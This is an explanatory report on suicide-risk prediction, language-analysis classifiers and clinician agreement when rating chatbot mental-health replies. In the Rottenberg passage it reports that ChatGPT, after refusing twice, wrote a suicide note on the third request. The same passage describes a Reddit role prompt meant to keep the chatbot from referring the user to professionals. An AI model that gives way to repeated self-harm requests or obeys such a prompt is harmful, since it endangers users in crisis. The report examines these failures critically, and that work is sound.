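| Berge and colleagues | 140 | 16% | 8% | 25% |
| Hansson and colleagues | 114 | almost a third | 13% | – |

The reviews include only people who died, so they can't show how many survivors had similar notes. The low percentages also combine patients who kept quiet, patients whom nobody asked and patients whose doctors wrote nothing down. In the study by Sellin and colleagues, 168 people saw a specialist in their last month, and the doctor recorded an assessment of mental state and suicide risk for only 29 of them. Berge and colleagues found no note about suicidal thoughts for 18 of their 140 patients, and counted those 18 as having had no such thoughts.

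When clinicians do ask, many patients deny having suicidal thoughts. In a study cited by Hayward and colleagues, almost 80% of psychiatric inpatients who died by suicide during their stay had denied suicidal thoughts the last time they spoke about them. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports on psychologist Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies of denial. Obegi says patients often fear shame, being accused of seeking attention, or being hospitalized. *Are you having thoughts of suicide?* found that worries about stigma were the most common barrier to an honest answer among 306 students with a history of suicidal thoughts. The students found it easier to be honest when they wanted emotional support and wanted the person asking to understand them.

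Some people who deny suicidal thoughts are probably telling the truth at the time. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reports that 11 to 17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. Others go from thinking about suicide to acting on it within hours. Denial is still not a warning sign, because the great majority of patients who deny suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide.

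### Predictions by clinicians and risk scales

Clinicians usually know much more about a patient than whether they have mentioned suicide, but the extra information helps less than one might hope. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that had combined at least two facts about each patient, such as earlier attempts, diagnosis and alcohol use, to identify a high-risk group. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

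That is a real difference between groups, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide. Sensitivity was 56% and specificity 79%, not far from the 46% and 81% that McHugh and colleagues found for suicidal thoughts alone in psychiatric settings. Large and colleagues expected newer studies to predict suicide better than older ones but found no sign of this. They also found signs of publication bias, which would inflate the published results.

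Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, reached a similar conclusion from 365 studies spanning 50 years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. Few of the studies had tested risk factors in combination, however, and Franklin and colleagues suggested that machine learning might do better. Nine years later, Teismann and colleagues write that even complex models do not predict suicidal behaviour precisely, and in particular can't predict when it will happen. They accept that such models could still help health services find groups that need more support. (Whether software can detect risk from the way people write is a separate question.)

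Clinicians' forecasts are no better. Teismann and colleagues describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and others of how well clinicians predicted self-harm after patients left hospital. The clinicians had judged 70% of the patients who went on to harm themselves not to be at risk. Around 80% of those they had judged to be at high risk did not harm themselves. So a company that hires psychiatrists to review transcripts can't assume they will know which users are in danger, even if they are good at judging a chatbot's replies.

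### Days and years

One objection to all these figures is that most of the studies counted deaths over years, while a reviewer cares about the next few days. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly. They think many people who died by suicide without having disclosed such thoughts probably developed them later, closer to their death. They leave open whether more recent statements predict suicide better. Transcripts could help answer this because they record what a user said and when.

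The Swedish reviews give mixed evidence on timing. Sellin and colleagues found that people with recorded suicidality died a median of 24 days after last seeing a specialist, compared with 86 days for the others. But Berge and colleagues found no link between recorded suicidal thoughts or plans and how soon the recently discharged psychiatric patients died. Both studies included only people who died, so neither shows how well a recent disclosure distinguishes those who die from those who survive.

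Suicide is also rarer over a shorter window. Teismann and colleagues illustrate this with patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. They combine published suicide rates with the sensitivity and specificity from Large and colleagues.

| Time after discharge | False alarms per correct prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 77 |
| 3 months | about 135 |
| 1 month | about 220 |
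| 1 week | about 660 |
| 1 day | about 4,600 |

The calculation assumes that the test works equally well over a day and over a year. This may be too pessimistic, since what someone writes could predict suicide much better over the next day than over the next year. But even a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give about 125 false alarms for each correct prediction over a single day. The ratio would be far higher among ordinary chatbot users, who have a lower base rate.

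### Care without a forecast

A person who says they are thinking about suicide is usually in distress, and that is reason enough to respond. McHugh and colleagues conclude that clinicians should keep asking about suicidal thoughts, even though the thoughts predict suicide poorly, because patients who express them are communicating something important. Teismann and colleagues compare suicidal thoughts to chest pain, which doctors assess and treat according to how serious it looks, without first predicting who will die.

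They recommend finding out what led to the crisis, what keeps it going and what the person needs. They also recommend brief safety planning, in which the patient and clinician agree on what the patient will do and whom the patient will contact if the thoughts get worse. Early studies suggest that safety planning reduces repeat attempts. An Australian health service that replaced risk categories with an approach based on severity and need saw 35% fewer people return after a suicide attempt, although the change may not explain the whole drop.

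Low predictive value should still affect how forceful the response is. In the example of one million people, showing a helpline number to about 1,200 survivors for each person who later dies is a very small burden. Sending the police to 1,200 homes would frighten many people and teach others to keep quiet. Hayward and colleagues warn that hospital care, especially when compulsory, could deepen the feelings of defeat and entrapment that may lead to suicide. They point out that suicide is much more common among people who have been admitted, but this is weak evidence of harm because hospitals admit the most unwell patients.

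### Telling a chatbot and nobody else

A transcript may reveal more than health records do, because people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reported in August 2026 that her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how serious her condition was, and that the therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found a log of nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop.

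Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes and cover letters. But she also used a prompt shared on Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry, and she told it she was having suicidal thoughts. According to the television station WKBW, the prompt instructed the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. The chatbot still advised her to see a therapist, make a safety plan and call 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

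An overseer reading this log would have seen a disclosure that Rottenberg's therapist never heard. If many users, like her, tell a chatbot what they don't tell a therapist, the sensitivity of stated suicidal thoughts could be well above 22% in chatbot transcripts, but one case can't show how far above. The case became public because she died, and reporters rarely hear about users who write similar things and recover.

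Laura Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have confided more in the people around her and might still be alive. That is plausible, but no one can confirm it from the log alone.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests without necessarily responding to her state of mind. It did not explore why she was unwilling to tell her therapist. It also refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time. A reviewer can mark that as a serious failure.

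### What to do with a disclosure and with silence

When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, the reviewer should treat the statement as a sign that the user needs care and check whether the assistant did the same. Whiteside says that if she knew someone was suicidal, she would talk about the suicidal thoughts before anything else, asking what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it. A good reply from an assistant might ask similar questions, help the user find a way to tell someone they trust, and make it easy to reach a trained person. A bulleted list that ends with a phone number does less, and Reiley thinks her daughter found advice in that form easy to ignore.

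If the user mentions a plan or an intention to act, the reviewer should immediately pass the conversation to someone with crisis training, despite the low positive predictive value. OpenAI, for example, has let users name a trusted contact since May 2026. If trained staff see a serious safety concern, the company sends the contact a short message without any details of the chat. The feature is optional, and Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that a user can get around it by opening another account.

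The reviewer should then record what the user said, when they said it and whether they mentioned a plan. These details are more useful than a label such as "high risk". NICE, which advises the English health service, tells clinicians in its self-harm guideline not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

Reviewers need to be just as careful in recording the absence of stated suicidal thoughts. If they enter both "the assistant asked and the user said no" and "nobody asked" as "no suicidal thoughts", they repeat the problem in the Swedish records. Neither entry justifies labeling the user "safe". Reviewers can also look for other signs of distress. Berman, in *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, studied 157 patients who died by suicide and found that clinicians had noted anxiety or agitation and sleep problems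 in most of them during their last 30 days. Many people who are in no danger of suicide also have these problems, so they are a good reason for the assistant to ask how the user is coping, but not to raise an alarm.

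## What software finds in speech, posts and therapy transcripts

Clinicians predict suicide poorly even when they know the patient well, and many people who die by suicide never state suicidal thoughts. Software might do better, because it can measure things a reader hardly notices, such as how much the topic shifts from one sentence to the next. Researchers have tried this on interviews with young people at risk of psychosis, social media posts and therapy sessions. The early results were often impressive, but the software usually performed worse when researchers tested it on different people.

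### How software measures language

The simplest programs count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a widely used dictionary, sorts words into categories such as anger, anxiety and the body, and a program calculates how much of a text falls into each. Anyone can check these counts by hand, but they ignore context, so "This heat is killing me" may count as talk of death.

Other programs measure coherence, or how closely one phrase follows from the last. In latent semantic analysis, a program goes through a large body of text and gives each word a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, based on which words tend to appear together. "Cat" ends up closer to "dog" than to "pencil". The program then averages the vectors of the words in each phrase and compares neighbouring phrases A and B:

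coherence = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

Coherence is measured here as the cosine of the angle between the vectors for two phrases. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when the phrases are unrelated. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, checked the measure by shuffling sentences in books such as *Moby-Dick*. Coherence fell as they moved more sentences. But a chatbot user who asks about share funds and then about dinner would also score low, which is no cause for concern.

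Newer systems use neural networks to turn a whole passage into numbers, so the word "bank" is represented differently in a passage about a river than in one about savings. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers go with which label. These systems handle context better than word counts do, but it is harder to see what they have learned.

With a recording, software can also measure acoustic features such as pitch, loudness and the share of sound energy at high frequencies.

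### Predicting psychosis from speech

People with psychosis may hear voices, hold delusions or speak in a way that others can't follow. Clinicians can use milder or briefer symptoms to identify young people at high risk, but most of those people never develop psychosis. It would be very useful to have a test that picked out the ones who will.

Bedi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 at high risk of psychosis for about an hour each and followed them for up to two and a half years. Five developed psychosis. Bedi and colleagues reported that three measurements from the interview transcripts separated these five from the rest with 100% accuracy: the lowest coherence between two neighbouring phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the person used words such as "which" and "that". When each person is plotted as a point using these three measurements, all five fall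 outside the smallest convex shape that contains the other 29.

Bedi and colleagues describe a test in which they left each person out in turn, drew the shape from the others and checked where that person fell. But anyone at a corner of the shape falls outside it when it is redrawn without them. A solid shape has at least four corners, so this test, strictly applied, must misclassify at least four of the 29. The 100% describes how well the shape fits the people used to draw it. They had also picked the coherence measure that worked best on these same people.

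Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, trained a new model on 59 high-risk people in Los Angeles, 19 of whom developed psychosis within two years. The participants had retold a story, answered questions about it and made up another. The model classified 83% of them correctly. This figure is probably too high as well, because 11 of the model's 14 language measures were ones that already differed between the two groups in Los Angeles. The team then applied the model to the 34 New York interviews from the earlier study.

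| Method, applied to the 34 people in New York | Found, of the 5 who developed psychosis | Correct, of the 29 who did not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech model | 5 | 29 | 100% |
| Best model using clinical ratings | 2 | 25 | 79% |
| Speech model from Los Angeles | 3 | 24 | 79% |
| Predicting that nobody will | 0 | 29 | 85% |

The Los Angeles model classified as many people correctly as the clinical ratings did. It found one more case and raised one more false alarm, but five cases are too few to show which method is better. Both were less accurate than predicting that nobody would develop psychosis, though that prediction is useless because it finds no cases.

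A fairer summary is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Los Angeles model had an AUC of 0.72 in New York, which suggests a real but modest signal. The test was not entirely independent, because three of the model's measures came from the earlier New York study.

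In Los Angeles, the software's measures were closely related to features that trained people had already coded by hand from the same transcripts, such as illogical thinking and speech with little content. The measures had no significant link with clinicians' ratings of the participants' symptoms. So the software probably picks up things that a symptom interview doesn't record but that a careful linguist could find.

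Only three of the studies covered by an April 2026 review, *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, specifically tested whether language predicts psychosis. Two are the New York and Los Angeles studies. The third, by Rezaii and colleagues, reached 90% accuracy using sparse content and words about voices and sounds. Studies more often compare people who already have schizophrenia with healthy people. *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia* describes one that distinguished the two groups with 85% accuracy, but this is an easier task because the illness is already present. Olah, Spencer and colleagues (2024), in *Automated analysis of speech as a marker of sub-clinical psychotic experiences*, say that validation problems are holding back practical use.

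*Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* (Tan, Lieu and colleagues, 2025) later tested speech models on recordings of 41 high-risk people in Singapore, who had 45 seconds to present themselves for a "most interesting person" competition. Twelve developed psychosis within a year of the recording, and none of the models predicted this better than chance. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.76. Coherence, the main feature in both American studies, did not differ between the groups.

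The models did better at identifying the 15 people who later stopped meeting the high-risk criteria. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, though the interval ran from 0.51 to 0.94. Tan and colleagues suggest that 45 seconds may be too short to measure coherence, or that their method of calculating it was less suitable. Their sample was also too small to rule out a useful signal. But a reader who knows only the 100% result from 2015 would greatly overestimate what speech analysis can do.

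### What is lost when speech becomes text

The Singapore study did find some differences. People who went on to develop psychosis spoke fewer words than those who recovered from their high-risk state, and their speech had more short pauses and interjections. An ordinary transcript would preserve the word count but lose most of the pauses and interjections. Tan and colleagues had trained transcribers mark the pauses using a visual display of the sound. They warn that automatic speech recognition makes more mistakes with halting speech, so it may be least accurate on the recordings where hesitation matters.

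A transcript also omits pitch, loudness and high-frequency energy. None of these differed between the groups in this study, so losing them might not have mattered here. For a voice assistant, I would at least record pause lengths, since they take little space to store and nobody can recover them from the text.

A transcript of a typed chat doesn't lose the user's voice, as a transcript of speech does, but it may still leave out how long they took to answer and what they deleted before sending. Short messages cause another problem. The Los Angeles participants' answers averaged under 20 words, which was too short for comparing sentences, so Corcoran and colleagues had to measure coherence between nearby words instead. Many messages to chatbots are no longer than that.

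### Classifiers trained on stand-in labels

Interviews with patients are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have used social media, where people sometimes announce a diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested whether this works in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They trained three classifiers to recognise schizophrenia on Twitter, each using a different stand-in for a diagnosis: following the account of a schizophrenia support organisation, posting a statement such as "I have been diagnosed with schizophrenia", or posting such a statement that psychiatrists also judged genuine. The comparison groups were otherwise similar Twitter users.

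They then tested all three on people whose diagnosis, or lack of one, clinicians had established by examining them. They trained a fourth classifier on other people from this group. All four used common words and phrases together with word-category counts.

| Label used in training | People with the label | AUC on similar data | AUC on the clinical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the support account | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
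| Reports a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Report judged genuine by psychiatrists | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that performed best on its own data did worst on the clinical group. Its AUC there was 0.20, which means it usually gave healthy people higher scores than patients, and it identified only two of the 20 patients. The classifier with the fewest training examples did best because those examples had the right label.

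The classifier trained on followers of the support account relied on their frequent use of "mental health", "illness", "stigma" and "thanks". Many of these followers were probably carers, clinicians or campaigners, so the classifier learned to recognise people who discuss mental illness in public, which the patients rarely did. It flagged a healthy person who had joked about being mentally ill. The classifier trained on the psychiatrists' choices missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

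Those psychiatrists agreed well on which reports were genuine (kappa 0.81), but they had only a few posts to go on, and the classifier trained on their judgments performed at chance on the clinical group. A company could easily have the same problem with chatbot transcripts. If its reviewers label conversations as worrying mainly when users talk openly about distress, a classifier trained on those labels will learn to find open talk about distress. It will miss users who are in trouble but talk about something else, and adding more labels of the same kind won't help.

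The size of the drop is uncertain because the clinical test group had only 29 people (20 patients and nine healthy participants). By a rough calculation, each AUC could be off by about 0.2 in either direction. The first three classifiers were also trained on public tweets, while 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, often from private accounts. Ernala and colleagues found that the language on the two sites was similar overall, but some of the drop may still come from the switch from Twitter to Facebook.

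The fourth classifier had better labels and the further advantage of being trained and tested on people recruited in the same way. It may partly have learned to tell Facebook from Twitter, because 73 of the 88 patients had shared Facebook data, compared with 32 of the 55 healthy participants. Its score of 0.82 would need checking at another clinic.

Mistakes like these were easy to overlook at the time. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* reviewed 75 studies and found no standard way of judging whether their results were valid.

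### Therapy sessions and recovery

The British company Ieso has data closer to what an overseer of chatbots would want. It provides the National Health Service with cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Therapist and patient type to each other in real time, so the transcript holds everything they said. Patients also fill in symptom questionnaires at each session, which researchers can use to measure outcomes.

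Michael Ewbank and colleagues used these records to study which parts of therapy are associated with recovery. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*, they analysed nearly 90,000 hours of therapy with almost 15,000 patients. Postelnicu's *Ieso Digital Health applies deep learning to clinical data* gives the number of patients as 17,500. A psychologist sorted what therapists wrote in nearly 300 sessions into 24 categories, and a neural network learned to do the same for the rest.

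Patients were more likely to improve when their therapists spent more of the session on techniques for changing thoughts and behaviour, reviewed homework and set goals at the start, and less likely to improve when more of the conversation had nothing to do with therapy. In a later study of about 34,000 patients, *Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes* (2021), patients who talked more about changing, or explored their own situation more, had higher odds of improvement, and those who argued against change had lower odds.

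These links show up clearly across thousands of patients, but they can still be far too weak to reveal much about a single patient. *A deep learning quantification of patient specificity* (2024) gives a sense of their size. Hitchcock, Funk and colleagues analysed 353,614 sessions with 65,030 patients of the same company and measured how specific the patients were, as in "We argued after dinner last night" rather than "my relationship is full of conflict". They then used specificity in nine parts of therapy to predict the final score on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27.

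| One standard deviation more of | Change in final depression score |
|---|---|
| Depression at the start | +4.65 |
| Specificity when discussing suicide risk | +0.29 |
| Specificity when discussing progress | −0.08 |
| Specificity during the main therapy tasks | −0.07 |
| Specificity when reviewing homework | −0.05 |

The share of variation that a measure explains grows with the square of its effect. By that rough calculation, the starting score explained about 250 times as much of the variation in final scores as the best text measure did. If final scores vary about as much as starting scores, all nine text measures together explain well under 1%. A model that used the whole text, not just its specificity, might do better. But knowing only how specific a patient was would tell an overseer almost nothing about whether that patient recovered.

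These figures are also easy to misread. Patients who gave more detail about suicide risk ended up with worse scores. Hitchcock and colleagues suggest that these patients had more detailed suicide plans or needed more detailed safety plans, so talking about the risk probably didn't cause the worse scores. Patients who attended more sessions also finished with slightly higher depression scores, likely because the service gives more sessions to people who are more unwell.

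### Checking a reported accuracy

What a software analysis can show depends on what the software was predicting. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, had a language model score 1,573 therapy sessions for qualities such as empathy and rapport. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of trained people, with intraclass correlations between 0.60 and 0.81. Clients disclosed slightly more after their therapists showed empathy or asked exploratory questions. The paper calls disclosure and emotional expression "client outcomes", but the same model scored them from the same transcripts. These scores measure how clients responded during sessions and don't show whether they got better.

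In *Association of machine learning rated supportive counseling skills with psychotherapy outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that clients tended to do better when software rated their therapists higher on exploring the client's experience and expressing understanding. This gives an overseer more reason to look at these two skills, although better therapists may also differ in other ways that affect outcomes.

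A model's measured accuracy also depends on whose conversations are used to test it. *Systematic review of machine learning utilization within outpatient psychodynamic psychotherapy research* describes a model that predicted patients' social functioning after a session from the topics discussed, with 75.6% accuracy. The 873 sessions came from only 58 patients. If sessions from one patient appear in both the training and the test data, a model can do well by recognising the patient. For example, it can learn that a particular patient always talks about their divorce and always feels terrible. Researchers should put all of a patient's sessions in either the training data or the test data, and preferably test the model at another clinic as well. *Machine-Learning-Based Prediction of Client Distress From Session Recordings* notes that few studies have predicted symptom improvement directly from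 transcripts while also following good practice in splitting the data.

Finally, the test group may contain a much higher share of cases than the groups the software would be used on. In Singapore, 12 of the 41 people in the speech analysis (29%) developed psychosis, compared with 17 of the 173 high-risk people in the full study (10%). When the Los Angeles model was tested in New York, it flagged 60% of the people who developed psychosis and left 83% of the others unflagged. Three of the eight people it flagged developed psychosis. With the same error rates, about 28% of its flags would be right in a high-risk group where 10% developed psychosis.

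Psychosis is much rarer among ordinary chatbot users than among high-risk young people. Even if a model trained on those young people retelling a story worked just as well on chatbot conversations, nearly all its flags would be false alarms, as with stated suicidal thoughts.

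## Getting ratings from clinicians and models, and handling disagreement

In a study by Ernala and colleagues, psychiatrists labelled Twitter users and mostly agreed with one another, yet a classifier trained on their labels performed at chance on real patients. Clinicians who rate an AI assistant's replies, by contrast, often disagree. Anyone who collects such ratings needs to know how much the raters disagree and why, because a remedy for one cause of disagreement may not help with another.

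### What a percentage of agreement means

Two raters who agree on 75% of replies may be fairly reliable or not much better than chance, depending on how often they approve. If each approves half the replies, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.5. If each approves 80%, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.22.

Real ratings vary in the same way. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical chatbot test called HealthBench, two physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, with a kappa of 0.51, which is what one would expect at that level of agreement from raters who approve about half the time. In the original HealthBench, physicians approved 77% of the time and, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas,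 2026), disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Their raw agreement of 77.5% is slightly higher than in the Japanese test, but by a rough calculation their kappa is only about 0.37.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a similar agreement percentage without the information needed to interpret it. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. OpenAI reports neither a kappa nor how many replies the experts approved, so kappa could be almost anywhere from poor to moderate.

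| Share of replies each expert approves | Kappa if they agree on 71% | Kappa if they agree on 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Random disagreement among raters tends to shrink a measured difference between two models rather than create one, so the improvement in GPT-5 is probably real by these experts' standards. But a verdict on any single reply could be quite unreliable, and developers train models on such verdicts.

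Kappa can also understate how well raters agree. If raters approve nearly everything, a handful of disagreements can bring it close to zero. A study should report the raw agreement, kappa and the share of replies approved, so that readers can tell these situations apart.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts agree when they rate language models' replies about mental health, where mistakes could be most serious. They wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied how severe each problem was and how directly the user described it. Four language models produced 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and practising together. Each then independently scored every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which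 model had written it.

| Factor | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of three | Mean score, rater A | Mean score, rater B | Mean score, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
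| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation. The values may be low partly because most replies scored around 4, which left few real differences between replies. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' mean score.

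That distance was larger for replies about suicidal thoughts (0.60 points) than for replies about ADHD (0.46). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). The psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies on hallucinations as about those on suicide. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and differ on how firmly an AI should direct someone in danger.

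The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits and recommends professional help. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92%. Of the 170 replies that rater A gave a 4, rater C gave 163 a 2.

Interviews after the rating explained this. Rater C gave high scores only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and few replies did. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

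Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values, but the scale may have contributed to the disagreement. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. A reply that suggests seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately might have removed much of the disagreement.

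The interviews also showed that the three raters had different broader outlooks. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't, even if they did little else. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Rater C emphasised culture and development, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

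These outlooks fit many but not all of the scores. Jafari and colleagues describe rater C as seeing the most potential harm, citing C's high scores on the two harm factors. On the printed scale, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Unless C read the scale backwards, C found the replies less harmful than the other two raters did, and also less adequate in most other ways.

Rater B said that raters also disagree because they have to imagine who will receive a reply, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two raters could disagree about the investment advice because one pictures a saver with a steady income and the other pictures someone about to pay the rent. Each rating may be right for the person that rater has in mind.

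### Why clinicians agreed more about VERA-MH

Clinicians agreed much better when they used VERA-MH, a scoring guide and automated test for how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had language models play ten users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each dimension as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant.

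The three clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two raters. Four LLM judges using the same guide scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' consensus, usually the rating that at least two of the three had chosen. These figures slightly overstate the judges' performance, because a majority rating is less prone to error than one clinician's rating. When Bentley and colleagues instead counted one judge as a fourth rater, agreement among all four was 0.76.

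The judges still missed some of the worst behaviour. When the clinicians' consensus was high potential for harm, the judges gave the same rating 77% to 85% of the time.

The clinicians may have agreed more than those in the psychiatrists' study partly because they answered narrower questions, on a form with 30 specific items. Raters can agree more easily on whether a chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts than on how much empathy it showed. *VERA-MH* (2026), a description of the test by its developers, attributes some of the agreement to narrower questions and a fixed order of steps. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a study of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, coders reached an alpha of 0.84 on whether a reply advised against a treatment. Alpha fell to 0.61 when they also had to distinguish between recommended, neutral and mixed.

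The conversations were also more varied. The designers assigned each simulated user a level of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and the chatbots' behaviour ranged from very good to dangerous. The clinicians used all four ratings often enough that they would have agreed by chance only about 28% of the time, but any two of them agreed on about 83% of judgments. If they had agreed equally often on a yes-or-no question, with each clinician approving 80% of replies, kappa would have been only about 0.47. Much of the gap between the two studies may therefore come from differences in the conversations and the rating scale.

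Simulated users may also describe their situation more fully than real users do. The clinicians generally did not know the assigned risk levels, but their estimates matched those levels 72% of the time. A real user in serious danger may ask only for a recipe. A simulated user also has no bank account or family outside the prompt about which raters could make different assumptions.

Rating whole conversations probably also helped raters agree. If a single reply doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts, a rater has to guess whether the assistant would have asked next. In a conversation of up to 20 turns, the rater can check whether it did. But a longer conversation contains more to disagree about, and Jafari and colleagues think length could raise or lower agreement.

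Finally, all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. They trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits and policies may have inflated agreement, and that nobody knows whether clinicians elsewhere would agree as closely. No one has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the agreement.

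Serious disagreements remained. In the most common kind, one clinician chose best practice and another chose high potential for harm. The scoring rules make this more likely because a single harmful item determines the rating for the whole dimension.

### Carelessness, unclear rules, values and missing facts

Some raters don't pay attention. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The team then removed 19 raters, about 15%, for poor work such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Such checks are worthwhile, but they can also catch careful raters. Rater C's long run of 2s, for example, looks careless, but there was a reason for it.

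Other raters read the same rule differently. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two clinical psychology trainees checked conversations against four safety rules. In the pilot, they agreed least on when a reply must include a crisis resource (kappa 0.51). An item about self-injury showed that the rule didn't specify whether self-harm included injury without any wish to die. One of the trainees decided in writing to count such injury as self-harm, but not disordered eating. In *Curbside Chatbots*, almost all the early disagreement was about whether a reply recommended a treatment or was neutral towards it. After the team clarified the distinction, agreement on the four-way question rose from 0.57 to 0.61 on a new set of replies.

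Differences in values are harder to identify. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority view of their lay raters with the labels of Google's safety experts, and the two differed on 34% of conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. The experts may be more cautious, but they also write the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have known the rules better. Aroyo and colleagues say it will take more work to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and badly designed tasks.

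HealthBench provides the best evidence on missing facts. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. A separate group of physicians had marked which prompts left out context or used ambiguous wording, and which raised questions that medicine cannot settle.

| Type of prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
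| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

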